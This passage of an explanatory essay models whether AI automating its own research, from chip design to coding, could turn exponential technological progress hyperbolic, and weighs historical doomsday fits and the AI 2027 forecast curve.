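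Engineers directed the work when they used past tools, so more computing power helped only as far as they could use it. Whether AI will have a larger φ depends on whether it removes that limit. In a keynote covered in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity*, Anirudh Devgan, who runs the design software company Cadence, credited transistor-level design, standard cells and reuse with a factor of about 10 each and predicted about 100 from AI. But a factor of 100 equals two steps of 10, so the trend won't change if AI's gain takes as long to arrive as two earlier steps did.

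### What AI has done in chip design so far

Google's AlphaChip is the most disputed case. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a system that learns by trial and error to place a chip's large blocks, mainly memories, one at a time. It is rewarded for short wires and little crowding, and practises on earlier designs. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and Google used it for its own AI chips, called TPUs.

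Igor Markov, a specialist in placement software, argued that the paper had not tested AlphaChip against strong existing programs. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, usually did better. The group also found that Google's published code started from block positions supplied by commercial software. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier designs, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. They also pointed to Google's use of AlphaChip in several TPU generations, which shows that the system was useful to Google but not how much better it was than the best alternative. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip improved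 one step of chip design, which place-and-route software had already been automating for decades.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps the versions that score best in automatic tests. One of its proposals removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Google's engineers accepted the change after checking that the circuit still worked, but DeepMind noted that the synthesis software used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

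The results of 2026 are larger. In June, OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom presented Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. They said it took nine months to go from initial design to *tape-out*, when the finished design goes to the factory. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* quotes OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, who put the usual time at 18 months to two years. But the two periods may not start at the same point, and SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out. OpenAI said its models sped up "parts of" the work, but it also credited Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers, so it's unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI. In an interview reported in Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the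 models found ways to shrink circuits that, according to human experts, people would have needed about a month to find.

In November 2026 OpenAI published more detail, estimating that changes proposed by its models had cut the area of the logic cells by about 13 per cent in Jalapeño's vector unit and 10 per cent in its matrix unit. It said that tests of the manufactured chip had confirmed the optimisations. It also reported a gain of "up to 14%" in power, performance and area over heavily optimised designs, on circuits for the flagship graphics processor of the chip maker AMD. The model rewrote the RTL code and used software from Synopsys to check that each block still behaved as before. OpenAI called this roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it has sent for manufacturing.

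The 14 per cent gain is a maximum, and OpenAI did not say how it was divided between power, performance and area. The German site Hardwareluxx pointed out in *KI optimiert KI-Chips* that it applies to individual blocks, so the whole processor will not become 14 per cent faster. The gain also comes from design alone, with the lithography, materials and yield unchanged.

A 14 per cent gain is 0.19 of a doubling, while Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips improves by about 0.59 of a doubling a year. If the whole chip gained 14 per cent, and that were a year's worth of circuit redesign, redesign would supply about a third of yearly progress. Doing a year's worth of redesign every five months would then shorten the doubling time from 1.7 years to about 1.2. Even on these generous assumptions, the trend line would become steeper but would not curve upwards. For it to keep curving,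 better chips would have to keep raising the productivity of the AI that redesigns them, faster than the remaining improvements became harder to find.

OpenAI's comparison of its successive models is only indirect evidence on this question. The company asked the models to speed up two small open-source processors and to design replacements from written requirements, in 9,881 scored runs with different budgets. At the same budget of about 112,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest on average at improving both processors. But the models could leave out features of the original processors, the limit on circuit area was loose, and OpenAI estimated the clock speed without the full physical checks that a commercial design requires. The test shows that newer models design small processors better, but it doesn't measure how much of that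 improvement came from better chips, which is what φ describes.

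## What shape does growth take when its output feeds back into research?

Chip progress has fed back into chip research for decades without changing the exponential trend of Moore's law. A stronger feedback loop could change it. How strong the loop must be depends on how much each advance helps the next round of research compared with how much harder it makes the next advance to find. The first writers on the subject described the loop but not this comparison.

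### The idea in its early texts

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". Good (1966), in the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can.

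The argument shows that a loop exists, but not how large its gains are. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one 5 per cent better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The improvements never stop, but they add up to only about 21 per cent. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a machine's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the machines it can design.

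Ray Solomonoff, who worked on machine learning from the 1950s, supplied the quantities. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth from AI improving itself. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a society that buys computers able to do computer science. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with today's human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the yearly spending on AI researchers. Then

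dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = k · c

In the first equation, the same money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set k, the constant of proportionality, at 0.173 so that the human community alone would double x every four years.

He guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion, falling to $100 million after forty years of the usual price declines. If people then spent $10 million a year, c would reach infinity in about 11 years. Spending $100 million a year would bring this "infinity point" forward to about 4.6 years, and spending $1 million a year would delay it to 21.5 years. A hundredfold difference in spending therefore changes the wait less than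 fivefold.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would occur, because infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid. He claimed only that the community's capacity would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He was also uneasy about assuming that costs would keep falling, since each past stretch of progress had needed a radically new technology, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. His second equation does not account for research getting harder. If the growth rate of x also falls as x^(−0.2), as Bloom and colleagues' data imply for chips, the infinity moves from about 11 years to about 15.

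*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil on which Moore's law continued at its old pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. When Yudkowsky asked whether that made sense, Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky argued that the pace of the trend depends on the engineers, not on calendar time. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, and the engineers then run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so infinitely many doublings take 36 months in total.

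He offered this as a deliberately naive extrapolation. He doubted the date and even the hyperbolic shape, and defended only the qualitative prediction that chips would improve much faster than before. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it absurd to expect them to take the usual year and a half to develop the next generation of chips.

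The economist Robin Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning. He argued that abstractions are easy to invent, and that forecasters should rely on those that have already proved useful in familiar cases. When he and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, nobody had measured the "difficulty" of chip research. Bloom and colleagues have since estimated it, which weakens Hanson's objection for chips. However, their estimate covers a period when humans did the research.

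### The single-loop model

The idea production function can represent all of these stories. Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, research input L rises in proportion to the technology level A. Substituting A for L in dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β), and measuring A so that it starts at 1, gives

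dA/dt = g₀ · A^(1+m), where m = λ − β

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Dividing by A gives the growth rate at any later time, g₀ · A^m. The exponent m is λ, the contribution of extra researchers, minus β, the drag from rising difficulty.

To solve the equation, collect the terms in A on one side and integrate from 1 to A:

(1 − A^(−m)) / m = g₀ · t

A(t) = (1 − m·g₀·t)^(−1/m)

If m is below 0, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress continues for ever but becomes steadily slower than exponential, exactly as it did for the frozen chip workforce described earlier, whose m was −0.2. If m is 0, the growth rate never changes and the solution becomes the ordinary exponential, A = e^(g₀·t). If m is above 0, the bracket shrinks to zero at

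t = 1 / (m·g₀)

and A goes to infinity on that date. This is the finite-time singularity of hyperbolic growth.

Since the return to research r is λ/β, m is above 0 exactly when r is above 1, provided that β is positive. When r is above 1, doubling cumulative research input produces more than one doubling of the technology, and so more than doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(−m) times as long as the one before, which is 13 per cent less time at m = 0.2. The shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, as Yudkowsky's 18, 9 and 4.5 months do.

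For a worked example, let the technology double every year at the start, so that g₀ is ln 2, or 0.693.

| Years | m = −0.2 | m = 0 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9-fold | 2-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 3 | 5.7-fold | 8-fold | 15-fold |
| 5 | 14-fold | 32-fold | 370-fold |
| 6 | 21-fold | 64-fold | 7,400-fold |
| 7.2 | 32-fold | 147-fold | infinite |

The three curves are almost the same after one year but far apart after seven. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to m. Halving m to 0.1 moves it from 7.2 years to 14.4, and at m = 0.02 it is 72 years away. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make the same point in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* about a model of the whole economy, where output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback is only just strong enough.

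They also trace the one-parameter version of this argument to the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who used it to test Good's claim. In that version a machine's growth rate depends on the capability it has accumulated. Decreasing returns make the growth rate fall towards zero, and increasing returns produce an explosion. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he was therefore assuming, without saying so, that returns are increasing (r above 1).

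The model also applies to Yudkowsky's example. If nothing gets harder and researchers' output rises in proportion to their speed, then λ = 1, β = 0 and m = 1. With an 18-month doubling time, A diverges after 26 months rather than 36, because the engineers speed up continuously instead of once per doubling. If β is 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues' data imply, A diverges after 32 months. The rising difficulty that slowed the frozen workforce so much has little effect here because the feedback is five times as strong.

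He also argued that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could only have made slower-than-exponential progress. That holds for a workforce of fixed size, but a growing workforce can sustain exponential progress even when β is larger than λ, so Moore's law alone doesn't establish that r is above 1. Another fact on his list is better evidence, that computing power had doubled faster than Intel's investment in research and factories. The same comparison gave the r of about 5 for chips.

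### Why exponentials are common anyway

In the single-loop model, growth is exponential only if m is exactly 0, and nothing in the model pushes λ and β towards equality. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call exponential growth the knife-edge between progress that fizzles out and progress that accelerates. Yet many historical trends have stayed exponential for decades.

When the number of researchers grows steadily for outside reasons, as it did for chips, the technology's growth rate settles at r times theirs for any positive β. If progress runs faster than that, the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If it runs slower, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and progress speeds up. Exponential growth is therefore stable under these conditions. It becomes a knife-edge case only when the technology supplies its own research input and outside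 input stays fixed.

Economists face the same issue with national income. Exogenous growth models assume steady technological progress without explaining it. This has worked well for industrial countries, where output per person has grown at a roughly constant average rate for two centuries. But Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that the growth rate of world output per person has risen over five centuries. They conclude that near-constant exponential growth is "not a fact of nature" and may be a poor guide if AI changes how technology gets made.

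### Partial and full automation

AI now does some research tasks and people do the rest. A simple way to model this is to let AI do a share s of the tasks and combine the two kinds of labour as

L = H^(1−s) · A^s

where H is the number of human researchers. This *Cobb-Douglas* form lets plenty of one input make up for a shortage of the other. Substituting it into the idea production function makes the feedback exponent m = λs − β. Growth is self-sustaining only if s is above β/λ, which is 1/r.

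The threshold is therefore low where returns to research are high. It is 20 per cent of research tasks when r is 5, the estimate for chips, and 80 per cent when r is 1.25. If r is below 1, even automating every task is not enough.

Below the threshold, the trend stays a straight line but gets steeper. If the number of human researchers grows at rate g_H, the technology's long-run growth rate is

λ(1 − s) · g_H / (β − λs)

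If r is 2, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and the number of human researchers grows by 10 per cent a year, the technology grows at 20 per cent a year without automation. The growth rate is 30 per cent with a quarter of tasks automated, 60 per cent with 40 per cent automated, and 110 per cent with 45 per cent automated. Once half are automated, growth no longer settles at a steady rate. The last few tasks automated before this threshold raise growth far more than the first few, a pattern that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find in their larger model.

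With full automation, s = 1 and H drops out of the equation, so the size of the human workforce no longer affects the growth rate. Then r alone determines whether progress speeds up or fades. With partial automation, human researchers are still an outside input that can keep progress going when the feedback is too weak to sustain it alone.

These thresholds come from the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which rules out bottlenecks. If the tasks left to people and the tasks done by AI are of little use without each other, adding AI researchers brings smaller and smaller gains, and the feedback weakens as it proceeds. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but calculate that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

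### Does the acceleration have to last?

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the best-known case against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems able to improve themselves would soon surpass ordinary human intelligence many times over. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", and that the defences by Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom don't supply the missing support. A forum post, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, recounts his argument that prolonged exponential or hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim that needs many excellent reasons. Ideas get harder to find, and even a slow decline in research productivity compounds into a large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

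Compounding difficulty doesn't settle the matter, because AI's help compounds too. In the single-loop model, each doubling of A multiplies difficulty by 2^β and research effort by 2^λ, so if β is smaller than λ, effort outgrows difficulty however many cycles pass. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the assumption that λ and β stay constant. Reaching infinity takes infinitely many doublings, and any measurement of r covers only a few. If difficulty rises faster once the easy improvements run out, m can turn negative long before the date in the formula. Genewein and colleagues, who cite Thorstad, agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They write that frictions in finite systems usually slow growth far short of the singularity and produce an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows where those frictions begin for automated AI research.

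Some philosophers have answered by defending a weaker claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. The paper behind *Rebooting the Singularity* defines the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, which doesn't require unlimited growth.

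The worked example shows why the weaker claim matters. Suppose m stays positive for only ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, and then collapses. Those doublings would take ten years on the old trend, 5.4 years at m = 0.2, and 2.8 years at m = 0.5. A forecaster who extended the old exponential would badly underestimate progress during those years, even though no singularity ever arrived. Thorstad's objection makes the date of infinity implausible as a forecast, but it is weaker against a few years of growth well above trend, which require r to stay above 1 over a much shorter range.

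### Delay and rising difficulty

The single-loop model assumes that a better AI improves research at once and that difficulty rises at a constant pace. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, relaxes both assumptions. The model borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak spreads if each case causes more than one new case. For AI research the number is

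R = χ·a / σ

The gain a measures how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. The factor χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment in the next system. The hardening rate σ measures how quickly research gets more difficult as capability advances. If R is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. If the whole gain survives and the parameters are constant, a equals λ, σ equals β and R equals the return to research r.

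Delay limits how fast amplification can happen. An improvement helps research only after developers have trained and released a new system, which Burtsev assumes takes half a year in the main scenarios. A small lead in capability can grow at a rate of at most ln R divided by the delay. With R = 2, the lead doubles every six months at best, and extra researchers or computing power cannot raise that limit unless they shorten the cycle. A fixed delay also prevents capability in the single-loop model from becoming infinite in a finite time, because the AI systems doing research today are those of six months ago, and a finite number of them can make only finite progress before the next ones arrive.

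Nuclear fission shows how much a delay can slow growth. Yudkowsky describes the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Its output took two minutes to double because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If all of them had come at once, the same ratio would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

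How long amplification lasts depends on how quickly research gets harder. In Burtsev's model, each research paradigm (a family of methods) has a frontier that capability cannot pass. Research becomes harder without limit as capability nears the frontier, so R eventually drops below 1. A scientific breakthrough can move the frontier outwards and start another period of amplification.

The simulations use a capability scale on which today's level is 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or broad human-level competence) is 0.5, superintelligence is 0.8, and the frontier is 1. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure chosen to match expert surveys, and superintelligence after 96. The scenarios below differ only in the gain a, and the highest R follows from Burtsev's formula.

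| Gain a | Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, R never comes near 1, yet the feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the third row, R is barely above 1, and only for a while, but AGI arrives 11 years sooner. Crossing the threshold therefore matters less than the single-loop model suggests, because feedback too weak to amplify itself can still bring a milestone forward by many years.

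These dates depend on values that Burtsev chose by hand for the gain, the shape of the frontier and the positions of the two thresholds, so they are not forecasts. Burtsev acknowledges that no direct measurements yet establish the values of the feedback parameters. The results about what would count as evidence of feedback are more robust. Spending more on research makes progress faster without changing R, so rapid growth doesn't show that AI is amplifying its own progress. Steady growth doesn't rule it out either, since R can pass 1 some time before the acceleration becomes visible. Several laboratories that each have an R below 1 can even amplify one another's progress if improvements spread between them quickly enough, and the effect would then not show up in any single company's records.

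## Can a fitted hyperbola date a singularity?

A hyperbola fitted to past data reaches infinity on a specific date. Since 1960, researchers have calculated such dates from historical population and economic output, so we can check how well their predictions did.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual account of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding slows them, and then their numbers level off. But people communicate and can pool what they learn, so a larger human population might grow at a faster rate. The simplest equation for this makes the growth rate depend on a power of N, the number of people:

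growth rate of N = a₀ · N^(1/k)

The solution is

N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k

This is the single-loop model again, with m = 1/k, and t₀ is the date on which N becomes infinite.

In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the formula N = K/(t₀ − t)^k to 24 estimates of world population N, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, with a typical gap of 7 per cent between curve and data. Because k is almost 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until t₀. The .87 falls in mid-November, and they chose Friday the 13th, which was von Foerster's birthday.

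The formula stayed close to the real population for almost forty years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2023 | about 50 | 8.1 |

The formula got the growth rate wrong much earlier. It sets the rate equal to k divided by the years left, which gives 1.7 per cent for 1968 and 3.6 per cent for 1999. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Because growth had exceeded the formula's rate in the 1960s, the population did not fall below the curve until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only the total would have missed the break for about a quarter of a century.

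The formula failed because birth rates fell. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half, leaving families with slightly more than two children. Birth rates fell by about that much without any worldwide mechanism. The population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

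*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) attributes the change to a broken feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as output rose, so higher output no longer led to more people and growth stopped speeding up.

### Later fits and their dates

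The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993. He assumed that people had mostly lived near subsistence, so better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer related population growth to population size over the million years ending in 1960 and estimated m at 1.22. The hyperbola fitted in 1960 implies an m of about 1.01. Kremer's model explains why a hyperbola might fit the past, but it depends on extra output leading to more people, which stopped happening.

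Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, refitted the curve with data to 1998. When they fitted all the parameters freely, the curve reached infinity in 2078, with k at about 1.9. They warned that such fits are "highly degenerate", meaning that many different sets of parameters fit almost equally well. To narrow the range, they added a wave whose cycles get shorter as the date approaches. Refitting this curve to eight versions of the data, with a few points dropped or added, gave 2052 ± 10. That estimate excludes the version that left out everything after 1970, which disagreed with the rest.

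Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is output, s scales the feedback, δ allows for depreciation, and B plays the role of m. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and they let him simulate thousands of alternative histories. Starting from 2019, half of the simulated paths reached infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of about 16 years either way.

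He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity only one possible outcome. Instead, the probability of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹ under the model. That figure assumes that the equation is correct, and there are historical reasons to doubt it. When he fitted the model only to data before each date, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90 per cent of the simulations. Output since 1990 has been unusually low compared with the simulations. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

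*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots 1/N, the inverse of human population, against time. On this plot, a hyperbola with k = 1 is a straight line falling to zero. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, the points lie further and further above the line. Before 1700, the population followed a different curve, which reaches infinity in 3130.

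The 1960 paper claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years and that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30. But by Yakovenko's figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth's reign would have been off by about 1,100 years.

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, from year 0 | 2026 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | Population, years 0–1998 | 2078 |
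| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Same, with variations | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman, preferred version | World output from 10,000 BCE | 2047 ± 16 |
| Roodman, longer series | World output from 1 million BCE | 2041 or 2060 |
| Roodman, population | Population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700–2000 | 2030 |

The two dates for Roodman's longer series come from fits that differ only in whether he used yearly figures after 1950 or one figure per decade. The late date for population reflects the fall in birth rates, which a fit made in 1960 could not include.

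### One curve or several eras?

The same record also fits a model without a hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) models two million years of world output as a combination of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant doubling time. Growth speeds up only when a faster mode becomes large enough to dominate the total, and then settles at that mode's rate.

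Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says that the much faster growth since the industrial revolution could come either from continuous acceleration or from a new growth mode. If growth follows a hyperbola, it should already be getting steadily faster. Under the growth-mode reading, which is Hanson's, growth can stay at its present rate for a long time and then jump. He projected a next mode with a doubling time measured in days, but that projection rests on only two earlier transitions, the arrivals of farming and industry.

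The steady growth of recent decades fits Hanson's account better than a hyperbola, which should have kept accelerating. But his method can't explain what starts a new growth mode, so its date for the next one is also an extrapolation. Roodman observes that a series of exponentials would also end in a singularity if the transitions between them kept coming faster.

### Why the date is so uncertain

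On a hyperbola, the time left before infinity is the exponent k divided by the current growth rate. The growth rate comes mostly from the last few data points. But k describes how the growth rate has changed as the population grew, so it depends on the whole record, including the oldest and least reliable part.

A small calculation shows how much the latest points matter. If k = 1, two data points are enough to determine the date:

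t₀ = (N₂ · t₂ − N₁ · t₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

Johansen and Sornette list the years in which the population reached each whole billion. Applying the formula to each successive pair, and then to 1999 and 2023, gives these dates:

| Data points used | Date of infinity |
|---|---|
| 1804 and 1927 (1 and 2 billion) | 2050 |
| 1927 and 1960 (2 and 3 billion) | 2026 |
| 1960 and 1974 (3 and 4 billion) | 2016 |
| 1974 and 1987 (4 and 5 billion) | 2039 |
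| 1987 and 1999 (5 and 6 billion) | 2059 |
| 1999 and 2023 (6 and 8.06 billion) | 2093 |

The second row gives the famous date, but the first and third rows give 2050 and 2016. If the population followed a hyperbola with k = 1, every row would give the same date. If it grew exponentially, the time left would stay constant, so the date would move one year later each year. Between the third row and the last, the date moved 77 years later in 49 years, so growth was slower than exponential.

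The date also depends on the exponent k. A hyperbola through the 1927 and 1960 points reaches infinity in 2010 if k = 0.8 and in 2042 if k = 1.2. The data don't determine k precisely enough to choose between such dates. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette fixed the date in advance and found k = 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050, so moving the date by ten years changes the fitted k by about 0.13.

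Old data affect the date mainly through k. Johansen and Sornette put the population 2,000 years ago at about 300 million, while the 1960 formula gives about 95 million for the same date. Suppose a forecaster fits all three parameters by least squares to the logarithms of five numbers: a guess for year 0, 600 million in 1600, and the marks of 1, 2 and 3 billion in 1804, 1927 and 1960. These are the results:

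| Guess for year 0 | Best k | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.14 | about 2072 |
| 200 million | 0.70 | about 2001 |
| 300 million | 0.52 | about 1980 |

Each curve fits its five points with a typical error of 6 per cent or less, so the quality of the fit is little guide to how uncertain the singularity date is. Estimates of the population in Roman times differ enough to move that date by about 90 years.

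A real study would use far more than five points, and better methods are less fragile. Roodman tested his preferred fit by raising all his output figures, and then lowering them, by amounts that were large for ancient dates and tiny for modern ones. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. His method predicts each observation from the previous one and projects forward from the 2019 level, so an error in an ancient figure has less influence. The choice of data still matters, though. Using data only up to 2000, he got 2031 with his own series and 2022, which has already passed, with an alternative series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

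The published error margins cover only some of this uncertainty. The 1960 margin of ± 5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed the date, assuming one particular curve. It did not include the chance that parents would start having fewer children, which is what made the prediction wrong.

### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. An accompanying forecast by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend in time horizons.

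That method gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. As in Yudkowsky's example, the shrinking doublings add up to a finite total. If the first takes five months, all of them together take

5 / 0.1 = 50 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. In the terms of the single-loop model, a 10 per cent reduction per doubling corresponds to m ≈ 0.15.

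The starting horizon does not appear in this sum, so an AI with a horizon of one hour and another with a horizon of one second would reach an infinite horizon on the same day if both had a first doubling time of five months. The AI that starts at one hour would reach a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) after 27 months, and the one that starts at one second would reach it after 43. With ordinary exponential growth, they would take 37 and 96 months. The 3,600-fold difference in starting horizon therefore changes the wait by 16 months on the superexponential curve and by 59 months on the exponential one.

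The 10 per cent by which each doubling shortens matters far more than the current doubling time. The curve reaches infinity in 100 months at 5 per cent and in 33 at 15 per cent. A few years of data are enough to estimate the current doubling time, but the rate at which doublings shorten is much harder to measure because it is a change in a rate of change.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It argued that the early dates came more from the shape of this curve than from any data, and that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing it. When titotal extended the curve backwards, it fit METR's earlier measurements poorly. Apart from the curve's shape, the model also sped up progress as AI began to help with research, so even the simulations labelled exponential curved upwards.

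Lifland's reply accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but defended superexponential growth. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If one is ever built, the horizon will have reached infinity in finite time, which an exponential never does. Lifland and his colleagues also argued that longer tasks may need fewer and fewer new skills, so going from one month to two could be easier than going from one day to two.

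This is a better defence than any available for the population curve. A planet can't hold infinitely many people, but an infinite time horizon only means that longer tasks are no longer harder for the system. The argument gives a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards before AI matches people at tasks of every length. It doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time. METR's finding that horizons have doubled faster since 2023 doesn't establish either point, because a switch from one exponential to a faster one, as in Hanson's account of history, would also produce it.

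The AI Futures Project replaced the method in December 2025. In its new model, the horizon depends on the computing power and algorithmic progress behind each system rather than on the date, and AI's contribution to research feeds back into that progress. Each doubling of the horizon can still require less of this input than the last, by an uncertain amount that varies between simulations. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did. The group attributed most of the difference to assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point.

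### What infinity in a formula means

Johansen and Sornette write that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Solomonoff had taken a similar view of his own infinity point. Johansen and Sornette estimated that population growth had begun to depart from the curve in 1970, about 80 years before their date for the singularity. So even a well-chosen date is at best an upper limit on how long the formula can hold, and growth may depart from it decades earlier.

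Roodman suggests three reasons his own formula could fail before the date it gives for a singularity. The formula assumes that each gain spreads instantly through the economy, which may be close enough when growth is 1 per cent a year but not when it is 1 per cent an hour. It also assumes that people always invest the same share of output. Finally, it leaves out the limited supply of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

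To explore the third omission, Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up natural resources that slowly replenish themselves. With resources held fixed, output exploded. When he let them vary, the explosion began about a thousand years earlier, but growth then exhausted the resources and output fell to zero. Before the downturn, the path of output alone didn't show that it would collapse instead of going to infinity. Roodman stresses that the simulation leaves out how people would respond, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast.

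Researchers also disagree about what comes after the population hyperbola. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed in 1996 that the yearly increase would peak near the singular date and the total would then level off. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase has already peaked, decades before his singular date of 2030. His own formula has the population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falling to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall mirrors the rise because he chose a symmetrical formula, and the data so far can't test it. The United Nations' 2024 projections have the population rising to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Their figure for 2026 is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he used World Bank data, which run slightly lower.

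All of these curves follow roughly the same hyperbola through the nineteenth century and most of the twentieth. They differ only in what their designers assumed would happen when hyperbolic growth ended, which for population depended on how many children people would choose to have.

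## How much progress does extra research effort buy?

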